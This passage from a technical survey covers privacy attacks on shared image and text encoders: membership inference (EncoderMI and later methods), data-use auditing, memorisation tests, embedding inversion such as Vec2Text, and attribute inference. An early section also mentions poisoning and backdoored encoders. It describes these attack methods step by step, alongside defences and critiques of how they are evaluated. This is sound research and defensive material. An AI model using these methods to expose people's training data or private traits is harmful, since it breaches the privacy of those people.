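Liu and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, so one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, plus the tiny allowance $\delta$. The method adds noise during training, which harms a model more when it has more trainable weights. The head for STL10 had only 10,240 weights.

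*Exact unlearning* removes the effect of deleted examples completely. Liu and colleagues deleted 50 examples and retrained without them.

The results on STL10 were as follows. The encoder was frozen except in the smoothing test, where full fine-tuning worked better.

| | Linear classifier on pixels | Network from scratch | With the CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging: accuracy | 35.2% | 55.9% | 97.9% |
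| Bagging: average number of poisoned examples tolerated | 3.7 | 5.0 | 70.3 |
| Smoothing: accuracy | 27.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Smoothing: average guaranteed radius | 0.295 | 0.625 | 1.482 |
| Private training: accuracy | 23.7% | 14.2% | 95.6% |
| Unlearning: accuracy after retraining | 35.8% | 75.4% | 98.4% |
| Unlearning: retraining time in seconds | 97 | 1,210 | 59 |

(The paper's introduction gives somewhat lower poisoning figures of 1.3, 2.8 and 68.8.) The gain was smaller on CIFAR10, which has ten times as many training images. There the guaranteed radius rose from 0.518 to 0.593. Even with the encoder, smoothing lowered accuracy on STL10, where the fine-tuned classifier was 97.0% accurate without any defence.

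The hospital would probably find the results for private training and unlearning the most attractive. It could protect its patients' scans with little loss of accuracy, and delete a patient's data in a minute instead of hours. But it would have to freeze the encoder. With full fine-tuning, retraining after a deletion took 9,380 seconds, and accuracy dropped sharply under private training in a test with a different encoder.

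All of these guarantees assume that the encoder is clean and its pre-training data is public. The 70 poisoned examples are among the builder's own labelled images, not the photographs used to train CLIP. A backdoor already in the encoder could affect all 1,000 voting classifiers, and the vote would then give no protection.

The comparison is also between having an encoder and having none. A builder with a private encoder of equal quality should get the same benefits without depending on anyone else, but few can afford one, so most builders get these defences by sharing. Liu and colleagues therefore give builders a good reason to share an encoder they trust, but don't help them decide whether to trust it.

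### Three questions to ask about a flaw

The claim that encoders are a single point of failure can be tested separately for each kind of flaw:

- **Does it reach many tasks?** A flaw that affects most embeddings does. One that concerns only stop signs is mainly the carmaker's problem.
- **Does it survive adaptation?** A flaw may harm every product with a frozen encoder and still disappear when the hospital fine-tunes all the weights.
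- **Can one repair fix every system?** A provider can correct the encoder on its own servers in a day, but the photo library must then embed its pictures again. The carmaker has to download the new weights and retrain its head, and the hospital has to repeat its fine-tuning. For some harms no repair exists, because a provider can't take back a private photograph that has already leaked from its pre-training data.

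## Finding out whose data trained the encoder

*Membership inference* means trying to determine from a trained model whether a particular item was in its training data. *Data-use auditing* does this on behalf of the item's owner. *Data Provenance via Differential Auditing* (2022) describes the auditor's task as deciding whether a piece of data was used to train a given model. Unlike an attacker, who can settle for a good guess, an auditor who intends to accuse a company needs to know how often the test gives false alarms.

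A membership test has a *true-positive rate*, the share of members it flags, and a *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it flags. Most experiments on encoders instead report accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy combines the two rates, so it doesn't show the false-positive rate, which matters most to an auditor.

### Why tests built for classifiers fail

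Classifiers tend to be more confident about pictures they trained on. A traffic-sign classifier might give "stop" a probability of 99.9% for a training photograph and 93% for a new photograph of the same sign. Older membership tests use that gap to infer whether a photograph was in the training data. They can't be applied directly to an encoder, which returns a long list of numbers without a label or confidence score.

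Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, adapted five older tests to image encoders. One treated the embedding as a list of confidences and was right between 49.5% and 50.7% of the time. Another built a downstream classifier on the frozen encoder and examined that classifier's confidences, with an accuracy between 47.3% and 55.1%. The second result suggests that someone who sees only the outputs of the carmaker's sign reader learns very little about whose photographs the company used, though a better attack might reveal more. The main risk is where people can get embeddings or weights.

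The best of the five tests reached 64.5% to 68.6% by comparing embeddings with one another, which turned out to be the right approach. It cut each picture into nine patches and compared the embedding of the central patch with those of the other eight.

### How EncoderMI works

Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of altered copies of the same picture. An encoder that overfits does this better for pictures it trained on than for new ones, so unusually similar embeddings are a sign of membership. EncoderMI, the first membership test designed for contrastive encoders, measures the similarity as follows:

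1. The tester collects some pictures and pre-trains a stand-in encoder on half of them. For this encoder, the tester knows exactly which pictures are members.
2. The tester makes ten altered copies of each picture and embeds them with the stand-in. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so each picture yields 45 cosine similarities.
3. A small classifier learns to tell members from non-members by these 45 numbers, sorted by size.
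4. For a new picture, the tester computes the same 45 numbers with the real encoder and passes them to the small classifier.

The test needs only black-box access to the real encoder. Liu, Jia and colleagues ran it on encoders they had pre-trained on 10,000 pictures each. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, it was 91.4% accurate when the tester knew the kind of data, the network design and the training method, and 86.2% accurate when the tester knew none of them. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 96.5% and 88.7%. Averaging the 45 similarities and applying a threshold was 86.6% accurate on CIFAR10 when the tester knew all three, so most of the useful information is in the average.

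These encoders were easy to test because each was trained on its 10,000 pictures 1,600 times. Liu, Jia and colleagues also found that the test became less accurate as the pre-training set grew, and providers train on hundreds of millions of pictures or more.

They also tried the test on CLIP, where it scored between 66% and 75%, and concluded that real encoders overfit too. The evidence is weak. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so they presumed that pictures from Google and Flickr searches were members. To get pictures that were certainly not members, they joined pairs of photographs side by side. Random crops of a joined picture will often show different scenes, so their embeddings would differ even if CLIP had trained on that picture. The test may therefore have detected the joins. Running it on an encoder that had seen none of the photographs would have shown how much of the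 score came from the joins.

Liu, Jia and colleagues tried ending pre-training sooner as a defence, a method called *early stopping*. In their experiments, the average similarity rose for members and fell for non-members as training went on, so stopping early narrows the gap. It also made the downstream classifier less accurate. Every builder using a shared encoder would lose accuracy to protect the people in the pre-training data. A service could instead disturb the embeddings it returns to mislead the tester's small classifier. Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest this but consider it difficult, because the test depends on comparisons among many embeddings. Disturbing the embeddings also would not protect an encoder whose weights are already public.

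### Do better encoders leak more?

In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that better encoders are less private. They compared three successively improved versions of MoCo, a contrastive method that compares each picture with others. Each encoder trained on 20,000 pictures for 2,000 rounds, and the attacker already knew 2,000 of those pictures. They measured an encoder's quality by how well the nearest embeddings predicted a picture's class. The results below are for CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. The last column is for an attack that feeds the raw embedding to a small network.

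| Network | MoCo version | Encoder quality | EncoderMI accuracy | Raw-embedding attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| Vision transformer | 1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer | 2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Vision transformer | 3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 78.8% |

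Leakage and quality both rise from version 1 to version 3, but not always at the same step. With the transformer, version 2 was nine points better than version 1, yet these attacks found no leakage from it. With ResNet-18, version 3 leaked much more than version 2 but was no better. Sun and colleagues also report that larger networks of the same kind were better and leaked more, which supports their case for a link between quality and leakage. Still, these figures look more like evidence that the training method affects leakage than evidence that better encoders necessarily leak more.

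The raw-embedding attack is a surprise, since Liu, Jia and colleagues had found embeddings useless on their own. The two papers also report different results for EncoderMI. Liu, Jia and colleagues reported 91.4% on a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo version 1 on CIFAR10, while Sun and colleagues got 49.4% on a larger ResNet also trained with MoCo version 1 on CIFAR10. The experiments differ in the number of images, the MoCo settings and how the attacker obtains examples of members, and it's not obvious which difference matters. A provider shouldn't take either number as an estimate for its own encoder.

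Sun and colleagues then noticed that members' embeddings had a different typical length (Euclidean distance from zero) from those of non-members. Their own attack fits one bell curve to the lengths for members and another to the lengths for non-members, then checks which curve better fits the length of a new picture's embedding. It reached 98.2% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet with MoCo version 3. Because the attack needs only one embedding per picture, limiting the number of queries per client would do little to stop it.

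### Membership or source?

Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested four encoders for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Two used contrastive training and two used masked prediction. They tried to determine whether a person had contributed to the training data, rather than whether a particular stretch of recording was in it. They cut each recording into ten-second windows, embedded up to 2,000 windows per person and averaged the embeddings. Then they measured how close each person's average was to the averages of known participants.

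At a target false-positive rate of 1%, this attack identified every participant in two of the five collections when the encoder was contrastive. On SHAREE, the collection with the most data, it identified 26% and 28% of participants with the contrastive encoders, and 15% and 6% with the masked ones.

Masked encoders also leaked membership through their reconstruction error. Li, He and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling* that such an encoder helps to reconstruct the hidden parts of a training image more accurately than those of a new image. Wang and colleagues found the same signal in heart recordings. For one masked encoder and one small collection of recordings, reconstruction error alone exposed 67% of participants, compared with 57% for the embeddings. A hospital that hides the embeddings and publishes only a quality score may therefore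 still reveal who took part.

These results depend on who the non-members were. Wang and colleagues took them from the other collections because, they argue, a hospital often trains on nearly all its patients and has few left for comparison. But the collections came from different equipment. One recorded 1,000 measurements a second and another 128, and converting both to 250 may leave traces that an encoder can pick up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may partly recognise the collection instead of the person, but reply that linking someone to a contributing institution is already a breach of privacy. That is fair, but a patient of the same hospital who never joined the study could also look like a participant.

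The test groups also seem to contain few people, because many of the reported rates, such as 33.3%, 57.1% and 66.7%, are thirds or sevenths. If a group has only seven non-members, a single false alarm produces a false-alarm rate of 14%, so nobody can verify a rate of 1%.

Sun and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested a published MoCo encoder. They used photographs from ImageNet as members and pictures from CIFAR-100, which are only 32 pixels wide, as non-members. An attack could do well by telling sharp pictures from blurred ones.

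Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how common this mistake is. They took eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests on large models, and separated members from non-members better than the best published attack on all eight, without looking at any model. In one collection, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members were pages about events after the start of 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best attack with access to a model identified 43.2% of members, while a simple count of the words in each text identified 94.7%.

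The collection closest to encoders, LAION-MI, consists of captioned images. To make members and non-members similar, its makers filtered the non-member images for quality, translated their captions into English and kept only pairs that a trained classifier had difficulty telling apart. Das and colleagues looked at the characters in the captions. Translation software rarely produces a Russian letter or a non-breaking space, so a caption that contained one almost certainly belonged to a member. Rules of this kind caught 8.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best real attack.

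These evaluations couldn't establish whether models keep their training data private. The laboratory experiments on encoders are more reliable, since CIFAR10's training and test sets are meant to be alike. For large encoders, Das and colleagues recommend DataComp, a public pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its makers trained CLIP models on random samples of the pool, so the remaining pairs can serve as non-members that differ from the training data only by chance, provided the tester applies the same filters to both groups.

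The concern also applies to newer attacks. In *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to describe a picture, use CLIP to measure how well the description fits, and treat a closer fit as a sign of membership. In a trial with 300 members and 300 non-members, a randomly chosen member scored higher than a randomly chosen non-member 82% of the time. But some pictures are easier to describe than others, which may explain some of this difference. A convincing check would run the attack on the same 600 pictures using a model trained on none of them.

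### When members are rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose a test catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members. Someone runs it on 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are members.

- Of the 100 members, the test flags 60.
- Of the 9,900 non-members, it flags 990.

Only 60 of the 1,050 flags are right, or about 6%. In an experiment where half the pictures are members, the same test would be right in 86% of its flags. In general, if a share $p$ of candidates are members, the true-positive rate is $T$ and the false-positive rate is $F$, the share of flags that are right is

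$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

The table shows this share for a test that catches 60% of members.

| False-positive rate | Half are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 40% | 6% |
| 1% | 98% | 87% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 86% |

The middle column roughly describes the situation of an Instagram user whose photograph was in the pool from which Meta chose the data for DINOv3, because Meta kept about one image in ten. The rates in the example are also realistic. When the attacker had full knowledge, EncoderMI caught 93.5% of members on CIFAR10 but also flagged about 10% of non-members. If 1% of the images tested were members, only about 8% of its flags would be right.

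A useful test therefore needs a very low false-positive rate, and studies of encoders have measured attack performance at such rates poorly. Sun and colleagues report the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but in their CIFAR-100 results every such figure equals, to rounding, 0.1% multiplied by the ratio of right flags to wrong flags at the attack's ordinary setting. For EncoderMI on ResNet-18 with MoCo version 3, for example, 74.4% of flags were right and 25.6% wrong, a ratio of 2.91, and the reported figure is 0.291%. These figures come from drawing a straight line from zero to the one point they had measured, so they seem to add no information about how the attack performs at a strict setting.

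A person with many pictures has an advantage because she can combine weak evidence from each one. If the test flags 30 of an artist's 50 paintings when it would normally flag five, that looks like strong evidence that the company used them. But her paintings resemble one another, and an encoder might give similar embeddings to altered copies of anything in her style, even if it wasn't trained on her work. To rule this out, she needs to compare the result with that for a set of paintings just like hers that the company certainly didn't use.

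### Audits that supply their own comparison

The artist can create that set before she publishes anything. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) describes a method of this kind. She makes two slightly altered copies of each painting, both of which look like the original. She tosses a coin to decide which copy to post and keeps the other secret. When the company releases its encoder, she runs a membership test on both copies and notes which scores higher.

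If the company never used her paintings, the encoder can't depend on how her coins fell. The posted copy will then score higher in about half the pairs, whatever her style and whatever the date or source of her work. For $n$ paintings, the probability that it does so in at least $k$ pairs by luck is

$$\Pr(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

With 100 paintings, 65 or more successes would happen by luck about 0.2% of the time. With 1,000 paintings, 550 or more would be even less likely, so a membership test far too weak to identify any single painting can still support an accusation. Using coin tosses also resolves the objection by Das and colleagues, because chance alone decides which copy becomes public.

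With a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, an artist who audits 1,000 encoders that weren't trained on her work should expect to wrongly accuse about two of them. The rate does not mean that a company she accuses is 99.8% likely to be guilty. She also needs enough paintings to test, because with fewer than seven, even a perfect score would happen by luck more than 1% of the time.

A company that uses only part of what it collects is harder to catch. If the test picks the right copy 65% of the time for paintings the company used, but the company used only one in ten, the test would be right 51.5% of the time over all her paintings. She would need about 6,000 paintings to have a 50% chance of getting a result that would occur by chance only 1% of the time.

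Marking is harder with encoders because contrastive training makes them insensitive to small changes such as cropping and recolouring. The two copies may therefore get nearly the same embedding, so the owner needs a mark that the training doesn't erase. The idea of marking data goes back to a technique called radioactive data, in which the owner shifts pictures slightly in a secret direction and later looks for that direction in the trained model. Marking can't help with pictures that their owner has already posted unmarked.

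### Limiting what any test can find

Early stopping and noisy embeddings work against known attacks. Differential privacy limits all of them, including those that nobody has invented yet, because its guarantee covers the worst case, as *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Applied to pre-training, the definition given earlier for heads becomes a limit on membership tests:

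$$T \le e^{\varepsilon} F + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test that flags 10% of non-members can catch at most 27% of members, so the test in the example above, which caught 60%, couldn't exist. If 1% of candidates are members, at most 2.7% of the candidates that any test flags can actually be members.

Mistakes in the software can void the guarantee, so providers need a way to check it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) uses coin tosses here too. The provider includes each of a set of test items with a probability of one half, trains the model once and tries to guess which items went in. If the training really was private, the share of correct guesses should hardly exceed

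$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$, 95% for $\varepsilon = 3$ and 99.97% for $\varepsilon = 8$. A higher score shows that the claimed $\varepsilon$ is false. A large $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees little privacy.

The usual way to train privately is to limit how much any one item can change the weights at each step, and then add random noise. This works poorly for contrastive training because, in a loss like SimCLR's, the score for each image depends on every other image in the batch, so one image affects the updates for all of them. ViP, a privately trained image encoder from 2023, uses masked prediction because it scores each image separately.

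Liu, Jia and colleagues warned that private pre-training could make downstream classifiers much less accurate. The loss of accuracy should be larger than for the small private heads described earlier, because the noise disturbs far more weights in an encoder. A provider can offset some of the noise by training on more data, since each item then has less influence on the encoder.

The strength of the guarantee also depends heavily on what counts as one item. If it covers single scans with $\varepsilon = 1$, a patient who contributed five scans has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 5$, which allows a factor of 148 instead of 2.7. Participants in the heart studies each contributed hundreds of windows, and often thousands, so a useful guarantee would have to treat each person as one item, which requires more noise. For the same reason, protecting single pictures needn't defeat the artist's audit.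 With $\varepsilon = 1$ for swapping one picture for another, her test could in principle still pick the posted copy in up to 73% of pairs, and with 1,000 paintings, a far lower rate would be enough.

If an encoder is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee extends to anything built from it without further use of the pre-training data. The carmaker's head, the hospital's fine-tuned copy and the library's index would all protect the people in the company's photographs without any effort by their builders. Only the company can provide this protection, and it must do so during training, because neither it nor its customers can add the guarantee to copies already in circulation.

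## Recovering training data, inputs and personal attributes

A membership test shows only whether an item the tester already holds was in the training data. Other attacks recover content that the attacker didn't have. An attacker might work out what was in the missing half of a pre-training photograph, roughly reconstruct a picture from its embedding in the photo library's index, or estimate a patient's age from the embedding of an X-ray. These leaks harm different people and need different defences.

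| Leak | What the attacker learns | Who is harmed | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of pre-training data | Part of an item the encoder trained on | People in the company's web photographs | The encoder or its embeddings, and usually a fragment or caption of the item |
| Embedding inversion | The picture or text behind a stored embedding | People in the photo library's collection | A copy of the embeddings, and usually access to the same encoder |
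| Attribute inference | A trait of one person, such as age | Anyone whose picture someone has embedded | The person's embedding, and other examples labelled with the trait |
| Property inference | A fact about the whole pre-training set | The company, or a group that the data describes | Weights or outputs, and usually many stand-in encoders |

Only reconstruction of pre-training data depends on the encoder having memorised individual items. An embedding describes its input, so even an encoder that had memorised nothing would reveal something about each new picture. Differentially private pre-training therefore can't protect the pictures that the library embeds later.

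### The déjà vu test

Suppose a photograph shows a black swan on a lake. If someone cuts out a patch of plain water and the encoder's embedding of that patch points to a black swan, the encoder may have memorised the photograph. It may also have learned that water often comes with swans. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, designed a test to tell these apart:

1. Split the ImageNet training pictures into a set A, a set B and a public set.
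2. Train one encoder on A and another on B in the same way.
3. From a picture in A, cut the largest piece of background that doesn't overlap the labelled object.
4. Embed this piece with encoder A, find the public pictures with the nearest embeddings, and use their labels to guess the missing object.
5. Repeat the guess with encoder B, which never saw the picture.

The test counts a picture as memorised if only encoder A leads to the right answer, because correlation can explain the cases where both encoders do. Some of the cases counted will be luck, so Meehan and colleagues also counted the pictures for which only encoder B led to the right answer.

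Meehan and colleagues concentrated on VICReg, a training method that pulls altered copies of a picture together without pushing other pictures away. After 1,000 passes through the data, more than 15% of the pictures counted as memorised, while encoder B alone was right for less than 5%. From the difference, they concluded that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training set. An attacker can also tell which guesses to trust, because the nearest public pictures mostly share one label for those guesses. Nearly 95% of the most confident 1% of guesses were right, although some of these would be right because of correlation rather than memorisation.

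Ordinary quality checks miss this kind of memorisation. Between 250 and 1,000 training passes, encoder A's lead over encoder B on their most confident predictions grew from under 10 percentage points to over 30. Over the same period, the gap between a simple classifier's accuracy on training and test pictures, a standard check for overfitting, changed by only a few points. Memorisation also depended on the training method. Barlow Twins led to far more of it than SimCLR, although the two methods gave similar accuracy on ImageNet.

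Most of these figures probably overstate the risk to people in the company's photographs, because Meehan and colleagues took them from the projection head, which developers usually discard before releasing an encoder. The embeddings that customers receive scored much lower, though they still allowed reconstruction of some training pictures. The attacker also needs the actual background pixels of a training picture, which Meehan and colleagues admit are harder to get than the opening words of a text. An attacker could plausibly get them from a published photograph with a person cropped out.

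They also used a generative model to turn embeddings back into pictures, and the embedding of the patch of water produced a picture of a black swan. The model's input was an average of the embeddings of the nearest public pictures, so the result is better read as a picture of the right kind of bird than as a copy of the original photograph. The nearest public pictures can still be quite specific. For some badger photographs, they showed the right species, European or American, even though ImageNet has a single label for both.

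The lead fell during the first few passes of fine-tuning, began to rise again after five, and had almost returned to its old level after 20. But Meehan and colleagues fine-tuned on the same pictures in set A, whereas the hospital fine-tunes on its own X-rays, which might erase more of what the encoder memorised about web photographs.

### Memorisation in CLIP

CLIP's training pictures contain many objects, so hiding one and predicting its label doesn't work well. In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) instead embed a training picture's caption with CLIP's text encoder, retrieve the public pictures with the nearest embeddings, and count how many objects from the original picture appear in them. A caption such as "lunch in the garden" doesn't mention the dog under the table, so retrieving pictures with dogs may be a sign of memorisation. They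 repeat the test with a second CLIP, trained on other data, to measure how much of the overlap correlation can explain.

The main measure is the share of training pictures for which the tested model does better than the second model, minus the share for which it does worse. For a model trained on 10 million pairs, this gap was 9.1 percentage points when measured by precision (the share of predicted objects that were really in the picture). For example, the tested model could have done better on 40% of the pictures and worse on 30.9%. The gap shrank as the training set grew from 1 million pairs to 50 million, but the models still memorised a few pictures strongly.

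Meehan and colleagues had found that training set size had almost no effect between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures. The studies used different training methods and size ranges, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to predict what happens at 400 million image-text pairs, the number used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

Both tests need a second encoder trained on separate data, which rules them out for most published models. One of the CLIP models took about ten days to train on 32 GPUs. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, replace the second encoder with methods that need less computation. For ImageNet, they train an ordinary classifier to guess the object from the background alone. For CLIP, they use an existing text encoder to find public captions similar to the one being tested, then use the objects in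 those captions' images as the prediction.

With this method, the researchers found that published VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO encoders memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 pictures. They suggest that the published encoders' larger training set helped. A published CLIP model trained on 15 million image-text pairs showed gaps of about 7 points, similar to those of the researchers' own model trained on 40 million.

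The lower-compute test works better for averages than for individual pictures. Different reference models agreed only about 40% of the time on which objects could be predicted from correlation, so whether a given photograph counts as memorised depends partly on the choice of reference model. The averages can also be inaccurate. With 100 retrieved pictures and all objects counted, the test gave a precision gap of 19 points for one CLIP model, compared with 5.4 in the original test. A company could use the test to compare two training runs, but a person in one of its photographs couldn't rely on it to prove that a model had memorised that photograph.

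### Whether a good encoder has to memorise

If memorisation made encoders better, a provider would have to choose between accuracy and the privacy of people in its data. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, argue that it does. They define memorisation without labels, by asking how much training on a picture $x$ helps an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of it. If $f$ is an encoder trained with $x$, $g$ one trained without it, and $x'$ and $x''$ two altered copies, the score is

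$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(g(x'), g(x''))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(f(x'), f(x''))\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and the averages run over random alterations and training runs. If the copies lie 0.8 apart without training on the picture and 0.3 apart with it, the score is 0.5 before rescaling. An easy picture scores near zero because both encoders already handle it well. Unusual pictures scored highest.

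Wang and colleagues report that memorisation in the encoder improved accuracy on downstream tasks, including tasks with quite different images and tasks other than classification. Suppressing memorisation could therefore reduce accuracy for some customers, and a provider that doesn't know their tasks can't check which ones would suffer.

Other experiments suggest that the trade-off between memorisation and accuracy is often mild. Meehan and colleagues greatly reduced déjà vu by changing one setting in VICReg's loss, with little effect on accuracy. Jayaraman and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights in CLIP, which lowered memorisation and improved accuracy. Their most effective measure, hiding 30% of the words in each caption during training, reduced the precision gap from 9.1 points to 3.4 and lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 25.2% to 24.1%. It also improved results on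 a test of how well CLIP handles attributes, relations and word order, so its effect on performance depends on the task.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) reports no trade-off between memorisation and performance in CLIP. It also reports that the images CLIP memorised most had wrong captions, and remembering a wrong caption is unlikely to improve performance. The text encoder contributed more to memorisation than the image encoder, which fits the success of hiding words.

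These findings are compatible if "memorisation" refers to more than one thing. The score used by Wang and colleagues rises whenever training on a picture makes its embedding more stable, which may well help the encoder with similar pictures later. The déjà vu tests measure links between a particular background or caption and a particular object, which seem much less useful. A provider can probably suppress many of these links with little loss of performance, but it would need to check this on several kinds of task.

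### Getting the input back from an embedding

Stored text embeddings can reveal the original text, though many organisations treat them as harmless because people can't read them. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced Vec2Text, which recovers a text from its embedding. One model first guesses the text. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder, and a second model uses the difference between its embedding and the original to correct the guess. After many rounds of correction, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). It also recovered patients' full names from embedded clinical notes.

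An embedding can have far more capacity than it needs to encode a short text. If an encoder has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 15 bits, so 32 tokens carry at most 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 12,288 bits. Vec2Text recovers longer passages exactly much less often, but a partly wrong reconstruction can still reveal a name or a diagnosis.

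Vec2Text requires access to the encoder that made the embeddings. In 2025, Jha and colleagues presented vec2vec, which can help an attacker who doesn't know which encoder the victim used. It translates embeddings from one text encoder's space into another's without needing any text embedded by both. It learns a translation that makes the unknown embeddings resemble ordinary ones in the known encoder's space while preserving the distances between them. This works only if different encoders arrange texts in similar ways, which the tested encoders largely did. The translated embeddings were good enough to infer topics and some sensitive details, which is much less than exact text. The attacker also needs a large collection of embeddings, so a single stolen vector from an unknown encoder remains hard to interpret.

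Pictures contain far more information than short texts. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits uncompressed, while an embedding of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,000. No method can recover every picture of that size exactly from one embedding, so a generative model has to fill in detail that the embedding lacks. The decoder used by Meehan and colleagues recovered features such as an object's colour and orientation, but a realistic face in its output might not be that of any real person.

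Some encoders also return a separate embedding for each patch of the picture. With 196 patches of 1,000 numbers each, the embeddings take up about 3.1 million bits, more than the picture does. If the photo library needs only one embedding per picture for its search, also storing the patch embeddings adds a large risk for no benefit.

Sharing an encoder makes inversion less work, because an attacker who trains one decoder for the company's encoder can use it on every database of embeddings that encoder produced, whoever owns the database. The decoder may work less well on the hospital's embeddings, because fine-tuning changed how the hospital's encoder arranges them. The carmaker's sign reader is a poor target because it discards each embedding after choosing a label.

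Jia and colleagues suggest a related attack on CLIP's pre-training data. The attacker adjusts a picture until its embedding is as close as possible to the embedding of the text "a photo of" followed by a person's name. A close match wouldn't prove that the picture resembles the person, since many strange-looking pictures can have nearly the same embedding. Checking this would require real photographs of the person and a second encoder trained without them.

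### Traits nobody asked for

Attribute inference works much like the carmaker's sign reader, except that the small classifier predicts a trait such as age instead of recognizing road signs. Someone who steals the photo library's embeddings can use the same encoder to embed public portraits of people whose ages are known, train the classifier on those embeddings, and then run it on the stolen ones.

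He and Zhang (2021) found that contrastive encoders are more vulnerable to attribute inference than supervised classifiers. A plausible reason is that a network trained to recognise road signs can discard everything that doesn't help with signs, while contrastive training rewards keeping any detail that distinguishes one picture from the rest. Providers also want an encoder to retain as much information as possible for tasks they can't foresee, and that information can reveal personal traits.

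Medical images can contain information about traits that people don't see in them. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. Given one patient from a racial group and one from outside it, the networks scored the first as more likely to belong to the group between 91% and 99% of the time. These networks were trained for this task, so the result doesn't show how much a frozen general encoder would reveal. Still, a hospital can't assume an embedding is free of a trait just because its radiologists see no sign of it in the scan.

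Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite a finding that most attribute inference works equally well on people inside and outside the training set, because it relies on patterns in the population. Someone who persuades the company to delete her photographs and retrain the encoder would be just as exposed to such inference when the library embeds her picture.

Property inference attacks try to learn facts about the pre-training set as a whole. A competitor might want to know whether a company used mostly indoor photographs, or what share of a hospital's scans came from women. Jia and colleagues describe a method for older kinds of classifier in which the attacker trains many stand-in models, some on data with the property and some on data without it, then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights. This classifier has to ignore the order of neurons within a layer, because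 reordering them does not change what the network computes.

That approach requires a lot of computation for large encoders. Training a hundred stand-ins, each with as much computation as the ten-day CLIP run, would take 32,000 processor-days. An attacker could try smaller stand-ins, but these might not resemble the target closely enough. Differential privacy does little to prevent property inference, because it hides the influence of single items but not the overall proportions.

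### Defences when the tasks are unknown

The owner of one finished product can discard information its task doesn't need, but the provider of a shared encoder doesn't know what its customers need. Any information it removes may be something one of them relies on.

**Noise on embeddings** protects exact inputs better than it protects traits. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in a 1,000-number embedding of length 1 moves the embedding by about $0.01\sqrt{1000} = 0.32$. This can badly disturb a method like Vec2Text, which needs the whole vector. A search compares the embedding with a single query vector, also of length 1, and that similarity score typically changes by only 0.01. Morris and colleagues found that a little noise spoiled most reconstructions but hardly affected search.

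However, a simple classifier for age also uses only a single direction in the embedding space, so noise small enough to keep search working usually won't prevent attribute inference. The noise would first affect customers who must distinguish very similar inputs, such as two speed-limit signs. If the service adds fresh noise to each reply, a client can embed the same picture 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth.

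**Adversarial removal of attributes** trains the encoder against a classifier that predicts a chosen trait, and rewards the encoder when the classifier fails. He and Zhang proposed Talaris, a defence of this kind for contrastive learning, and reported that it reduced attribute inference while keeping the encoder useful. But the provider has to choose the traits in advance and find examples labelled with them, which a set of unlabelled web photographs doesn't include. Removing signs of age may also make the hospital's system worse at detecting diseases that mostly affect older people. A stronger classifier might still find traces of a trait that the one used in training missed.

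**Encryption** doesn't reduce accuracy, because the embeddings are the same after decryption. It protects them from a thief who copies the library's disks without the key, but not from an intruder on the running server, which normally has to decrypt embeddings to search them. Methods for computing on encrypted data avoid this decryption, but they are slow, especially for a search through millions of pictures.

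Multiplying every embedding by a secret rotation matrix $Q$ takes less computation than encryption but gives weaker protection. Similarities don't change, since $(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a \cdot b$, so search works as before. But if each embedding has 1,000 numbers, an attacker who knows the originals of about 1,000 rotated embeddings can calculate $Q$. The success of vec2vec suggests that an attacker might not even need known examples, because the arrangement of the embeddings might be enough.

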